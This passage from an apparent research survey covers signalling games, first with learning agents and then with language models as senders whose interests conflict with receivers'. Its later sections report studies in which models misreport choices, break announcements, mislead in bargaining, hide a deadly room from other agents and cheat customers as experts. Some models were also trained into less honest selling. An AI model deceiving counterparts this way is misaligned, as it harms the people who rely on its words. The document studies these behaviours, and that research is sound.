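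The improvement over equilibrium was found in simulation, not proved, and it depends on how the sender learns. Reducing experimentation slowly benefited both sides when their interests were aligned, but when interests conflicted, slowing the reduction beyond some point lowered the sender's payoff. The chart of this effect is rescaled, so it is unclear whether the payoff ever drops below the equilibrium level. A designer who does not know how far the users' interests differ from the platform's would not know how quickly to reduce experimentation.

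Calvano and colleagues conclude that even a platform that could calculate the best equilibrium might prefer to let a learning algorithm give its advice. Because the algorithm adjusts each message to recent rewards, it would serve as a kind of commitment and make the advice more useful than a strategic adviser could credibly make it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the receiver knowing what each message means at every stage of the cycle. A host who took the suggestions at face value, or relied on what they had meant last month, would misread them. Calvano and colleagues' theoretical results still hold if the receiver has to learn the code, provided that it eventually learns far faster than the sender. They suspect that a slow receiver would make the outcome less informative, and that the cycle might then break down into babbling, but they have not tested this.

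### Why one pair settles and the other cycles

Two studies use the same game and the same update rule for the sender but disagree about whether learning settles down. Much of the disagreement is probably due to how they treat unused messages.

In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the agents' code remains stable because experimentation gradually falls to zero. Once the agents have settled on a code, the sender stops trying unused messages. The receiver's table keeps the last response it learned for each of them, and at the end of these runs those responses gave the sender no reason to try the messages again.

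In Calvano and colleagues' model, the sender keeps sending a random message in one round out of 1,000, and the receiver recalculates its response to every message from the sender's current behaviour. An unused message therefore always brings an action of 0.5, which the sender in some state will prefer to the action it currently gets. A rare experiment is enough to undermine any code, as long as the receiver interprets it correctly.

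Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A receiver that always gives the best reply probably does not cause cycling by itself. Condorelli and Furlan cite theoretical work in which players who keep switching to their best replies end up at the most informative equilibrium. The two studies' simulations also differ in their number of states, and Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature 20 times faster. The most useful next experiment would be to run both kinds of receiver with both kinds of experimentation in the same game.

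### Is the equilibrium limit a limit on learners?

These results can be used to test Garrido-Merchán's claim that Crawford and Sobel's bound is "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". The claim implies that an informative protocol will not persist through training unless it is an equilibrium.

Condorelli and Furlan's results fit this claim well. Their agents stayed within the limit, fell short of it at low biases, and gained nothing from extra messages. The limit seems to be a good guide to the most that learners can achieve if they stop experimenting and settle into stable behavior.

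Calvano and colleagues' results contradict the claim as it applies to the amount of information that learners can exchange, though it is right about protocols with fixed meanings. With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, their sender conveys more than any equilibrium allows, and does so indefinitely. No code survives, including the equilibrium codes, because the meanings of the messages keep changing, but information continues to flow while one code replaces another.

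The circle game also poses a difficulty for the claim. Networks with separate rewards communicated at moderate biases, even though the usual partition equilibria do not exist for any bias between 0° and 180°. This evidence is weaker, because other kinds of equilibrium might exist and the researchers selected the best settings, but it has the advantage that both agents were learning. Wagner's zero-sum populations showed that information can pass out of equilibrium even under total conflict. Neither side could profit from it in the long run in that case, but both can when their interests partly overlap.

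The claim assumes that training ends in an equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán's own monograph lists impossibility results that rule out any general guarantee that independent learners will converge to one. A coarse code is therefore not always the right answer for agents with conflicting rewards, and the number of distinct messages they use does not reliably measure how far their rewards diverge.

None of these studies has yet shown two ordinary learners exceeding the bound in Crawford and Sobel's own game. The sender that exceeded it faced a receiver that knew its code perfectly. This knowledge let the receiver use biased messages, although it neither shared the sender's aim nor believed that it did. It is still an open question how much of the advantage would remain if the receiver had to learn the code from experience while the code kept changing.

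## Language models as senders with interests of their own, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a large body of human writing. Two such models could play Lewis's two-state game without inventing a protocol, because the sender could write "it is the first state" and the receiver would understand. The joint exploration problem disappears, since the signal has a meaning before any receiver has acted on it.

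The receiver may understand a sentence and still have reason to doubt it. The babbling equilibrium still exists when agents share a language, but each message then has an obvious meaning, and a receiver that relies on that meaning can be deceived from the first round.

Developers also train most language models to be helpful and honest assistants. This training can act as a shared-intent assumption. A model may inform or believe a rival, even if the game's payoffs do not justify it, because it learned to converse in settings where speaker and listener were on the same side. In most of these experiments, the payoffs appear only in the model's prompt, the text it responds to. Since the model's score does not change its network, its "interest" is only an instruction that it may or may not follow.

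### Eight models in the 1982 game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that tests eight language models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. Four models answer directly (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The other four (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers preregistered their plan for the first four and added the reasoning models later.

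The prompt gave the true value, a number between 0 and 1, along with the bias and the sender's payoff rule, and asked for one short message. Each model received the same 200 true values at a bias of zero and at four positive biases, and under three wordings of the prompt: a neutral one, one that instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that included the sentence "Accurate and honest communication is important."

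No second model read the messages. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from a sample of messages and true values what each kind of message implied, then chose an action for messages outside that sample. To measure how much got through, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the scale into 20 equal bins. If *p*(*r*, *c*) is the share of rounds in which the truth lies in bin *r* and the receiver's action in bin *c*, the information transmitted is

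*I* = Σ *p*(*r*, *c*) log₂ [ *p*(*r*, *c*) / (*p*(*r*) *p*(*c*)) ].

They divided this by the amount needed to identify the bin exactly, which is about 4.32 bits when every bin is equally likely, so full honesty scores 1 and babbling scores 0. At a bias of 0.12, the best equilibrium has two intervals that meet at 0.26. Reporting the right interval conveys about 0.79 bits, for a score of 0.18, so a sender that scores well above 0.18 reveals more than it would in the best equilibrium. They also counted the distinct steps in the receiver's action as the truth rose and compared that count with the largest number of intervals possible.

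All eight models revealed too much by this standard. The averages in the next table leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information, best equilibrium | Information, models | Sender's loss, best equilibrium | Sender's median loss, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
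| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

Information fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but it started near the maximum and stayed far above the equilibrium level.

However, the models usually reported the true value plus the bias instead of the true value itself. With a true value of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, they would report 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum, while an honest report would have been 0.01 away. About a third of those reports were responses to the prompt that asked for honesty, so the request made almost no difference.

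Such a message is informative but false, and its effect depends on the receiver. The statistical receiver learned to subtract the 0.12 and chose 0.40, which left the sender with a loss of 0.0144, the same as if it had been honest. A receiver that took "0.52" literally would have left the sender with no loss and itself with a loss of 0.0144. In the terms of Cai and Wang's laboratory study, a sender sends such a message if it expects the receiver to believe it. The benchmark therefore gives little support to the idea that a habit of honesty explains the extra information. A model may just be reporting the number that its instructions describe as its preferred action.

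The result also does not rule out that the models can be strategic. The receiver corrected for any constant exaggeration, so a vaguer message could only hurt the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested what these models would do if vagueness helped the sender.

### A hint about the number of intervals

In another set of runs, the researchers told each sender how many intervals the equilibrium divides the scale into. They searched the text of each message for an interval whose endpoints were within 0.005 of those of an equilibrium interval. The next table shows how often the models' messages included one.

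| Model | Bias 0.01 | Bias 0.04 | Bias 0.08 | Bias 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 99% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 41% | 45% | 20% | 21% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a bias of 0.01, the hint lowered the four reasoning models' information scores to between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. None of them had used the equilibrium code without the hint. Across all eight models and four biases, the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 cases.

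A model could state the right interval without calculating it, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in the training data. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore also gave the models a false hint, which specified two more intervals than any equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, depending on the bias. No other model did so in more than 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 tended to follow the false hint, using labels such as "Interval 9". Its success with the correct hint could therefore mean either that it calculated the intervals or that it produces intervals for any number it is given.

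The first analysis of these runs got the result backwards because senders that can use a whole language can put the same content in many forms. Experiments that give agents a fixed list of symbols avoid this risk. The program took the first number in each message as the report, so "Interval 7" became 7, and an interval that began at 0.51 became 0.51. GPT-5.5 had stated the seven-interval code to six decimal places in 80% of its messages at the lowest bias, but the program scored it as a two-step sender with an information score of 0.17. With a separate rule for reading each form of message, the figures were six steps and 0.54.

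### Different payoffs, different lies

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), first posted in April 2025, tested whether language models lie more when they can gain from it. Each of 18 models, mostly older ones, chose one of two actions and sent a message to another player. The model's choice was private, and nobody told it to deceive. In a game of pure conflict, 11 of the 18 misreported their choice more often than when every payoff was zero. Eleven also misreported more when the other player had yet to move and the message could still influence that move. The highest rates were around 50%, the rate at which a known enemy lies in the equilibrium of the two-state game.

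Common interest did not make the messages reliable, though. Only four models lied significantly more under pure conflict than in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both choose the ambitious option. A player who chooses it alone gets nothing, while the other option is safe. The models announced the ambitious option and took the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves in case the partner let them down. The experiment did not test whether a partner would have believed them.

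Repetition gives the other players a chance to respond. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports on groups of five agents that played six games for ten rounds each, announcing their actions before they took them. In one game, everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its announcements in that game, and GPT-5.2 did so in 15.3% of cases. In another game, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish at the others' expense. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in this game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of them in the first round and 6% in the second.

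The rate of broken promises is a poor measure of how much information the announcements conveyed. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the diners' game, but it unexpectedly did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its five copies averaged 2.99 points each, while the copies of GPT-5.2, which all ordered the expensive dish, got 2.00. An announcement that is nearly always the same carries almost no information, whether true or false, so the Llama agents must have reached the better outcome without relying on the announcements.

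When Shi and colleagues put different models in the same group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The agents shared a language but had no convention about how far an announcement commits the speaker.

### Does the talk do the work?

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) compared play with and without messages. Pairs of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four games in which the players' interests ranged from conflicting to aligned. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent always earns more by choosing B, but both earn more if both choose A than if both choose B. In Harmony, A is better for an agent whatever its partner does. Having each agent send one sentence before every round raised the share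 of rounds in which both chose A by 26 to 30 percentage points in all four games. Average payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 5, also rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round.

Part of the benefit of messages probably came from text that steadied erratic players rather than from the exchange of intentions. That part has more to do with how small language models work than with trust between parties in conflict. The effect in Harmony suggests this, because an agent that wants points has no use for a message in a game where A is always the better choice. Without messages, many of the models had been alternating between A and B, and 91.5% of the agents based on one of them, Qwen 2.5, changed their action after every round. Across the whole experiment, messages cut the rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

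Bargaining gives the parties a clearer reason to listen. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had models haggle over groceries. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and any price in between benefited both. In some runs, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its opponent's. Another model read the transcripts and rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

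All five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were dishonest when informed, with average ratings between 1.0 and 1.3. They seldom lied outright, but they misled the other side or withheld information that would have helped it. Uninformed agents were mildly credulous, at 2.3 to 2.7. Yet the uninformed side got the better price, taking between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade, whereas theory predicts that the informed side would take most of them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers, towards which the informed side made concessions. The agents exchanged both offers and messages in every run, so the effect of the misleading messages cannot be isolated from the prices.

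### Warnings and bargains

Some receivers trust too little. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, November 2026) describes a game in which four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is deadly. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and agents in a larger group score nothing. An agent in the deadly room loses 1. One agent knows which room is deadly, but the others do not know that anyone does.

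The informed agent's interests only partly overlap with those of the other three. If one agent takes the deadly room and the others spread out, the four score 5 in total and the informed agent gets 2. If everyone avoids the deadly room, the four can score up to 6 in total, but two agents have to share a room, and the informed agent may be one of them. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own score, and the informed agent is also told that its knowledge is secret.

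Eight models each took the informed role 49 times, in groups of four different models. Casey and colleagues classed 73% of the runs as deceptive, counting silence as well as lies. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which usually named the deadly room, and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models mostly proposed the deadly room to somebody else, while Grok mostly kept quiet. In most of the eight models, honesty did not override the stated payoffs.

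Honest warnings had surprisingly little effect. Someone entered the deadly room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent named it, compared with 95% of the other runs. Agents that voiced doubts about an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that voiced none.

In another version, the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, but not who. The payoffs stayed the same, but deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive, and Grok often denied knowing anything. When the informed agent gave an honest warning, somebody entered the deadly room in only one of 229 runs, compared with 88% of honest runs without this announcement.

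The listeners had learned that there was something to know, but nothing new about the speaker's motives. In the original game, doubt was sensible because the warning came from an agent with no apparent source of information and an obvious reason to want a room to itself. A receiver has to believe that the sender is both informed and willing to share what it knows. The friend-or-enemy calculation assumed that the sender was informed.

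Other receivers trust senders for bad reasons. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, March 2026) simulates a market in which GPT-5.1 plays both experts and customers. Half of the customers have a big problem and half a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A treatment that costs the expert 6 solves either problem, while one that costs 2 solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who must accept the treatment the chosen expert recommends.

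When customers can verify which treatment they received, they can infer the expert's incentives from the prices. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 on either, and has no reason to lie. If the expensive treatment is priced at 5 instead, the expert loses 1 on it and earns more by recommending the cheap one to everybody. The customer can then expect a gain of only 2, compared with 5 under the first price list, even though the second list is cheaper. Erlei and Meub found that customers focused on how low the prices were and neglected the profit margins. Over 16 rounds most customers entered the market, and experts without instructions to care about others kept cheating them. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had little consistent effect. Instructions to care about fairness or the total gain nearly eliminated cheating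 in the one-shot market.

### Inherited language and learned habits

When agents develop a code from scratch, a sender that overuses a message changes what the receiver infers from it and loses its advantage, as happened in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. English lacks this protection because a word like "safe" gets its meaning from everyone's use of it, so one language model's misuse does not change that meaning. A model that starts fresh with each partner and reads messages literally can therefore remain exploitable, whereas a receiver that learned every meaning from its own rewards would eventually stop responding to the misused message.

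Separating the effect of training from the effect of the payoffs requires changing the model while keeping the game the same. Casey and colleagues did this using an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 31B as its listeners. The unmodified model was deceptive in 86% of runs. They then altered its internal activity as it ran, pushing it in a direction that earlier research had linked to honest answers. At the strongest setting, deception fell to 0% and no listener entered the deadly room, but the model had a food room to itself in only 27% of runs, down from 80%.

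Retraining the model for honesty reduced deception almost as far, to 6%, but a listener still entered the deadly room in 22% of runs. The retrained model gave short warnings, which 37% of listeners questioned, while only 4% questioned the steered model's longer ones. The payoffs were identical throughout, so the disposition engineers had given the sender determined whether it informed its rivals, and the form of its warnings may have affected whether they believed it.

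Training can also make a model less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for its profits as a seller who knew both limits. Its honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points, although deception was not part of the reward. The change showed more in its offers than in its wording, which remained bland. Prices rose by 35% or 47% of the available gains, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded the most that the buyer, an untrained copy of the same model, could pay without a loss.
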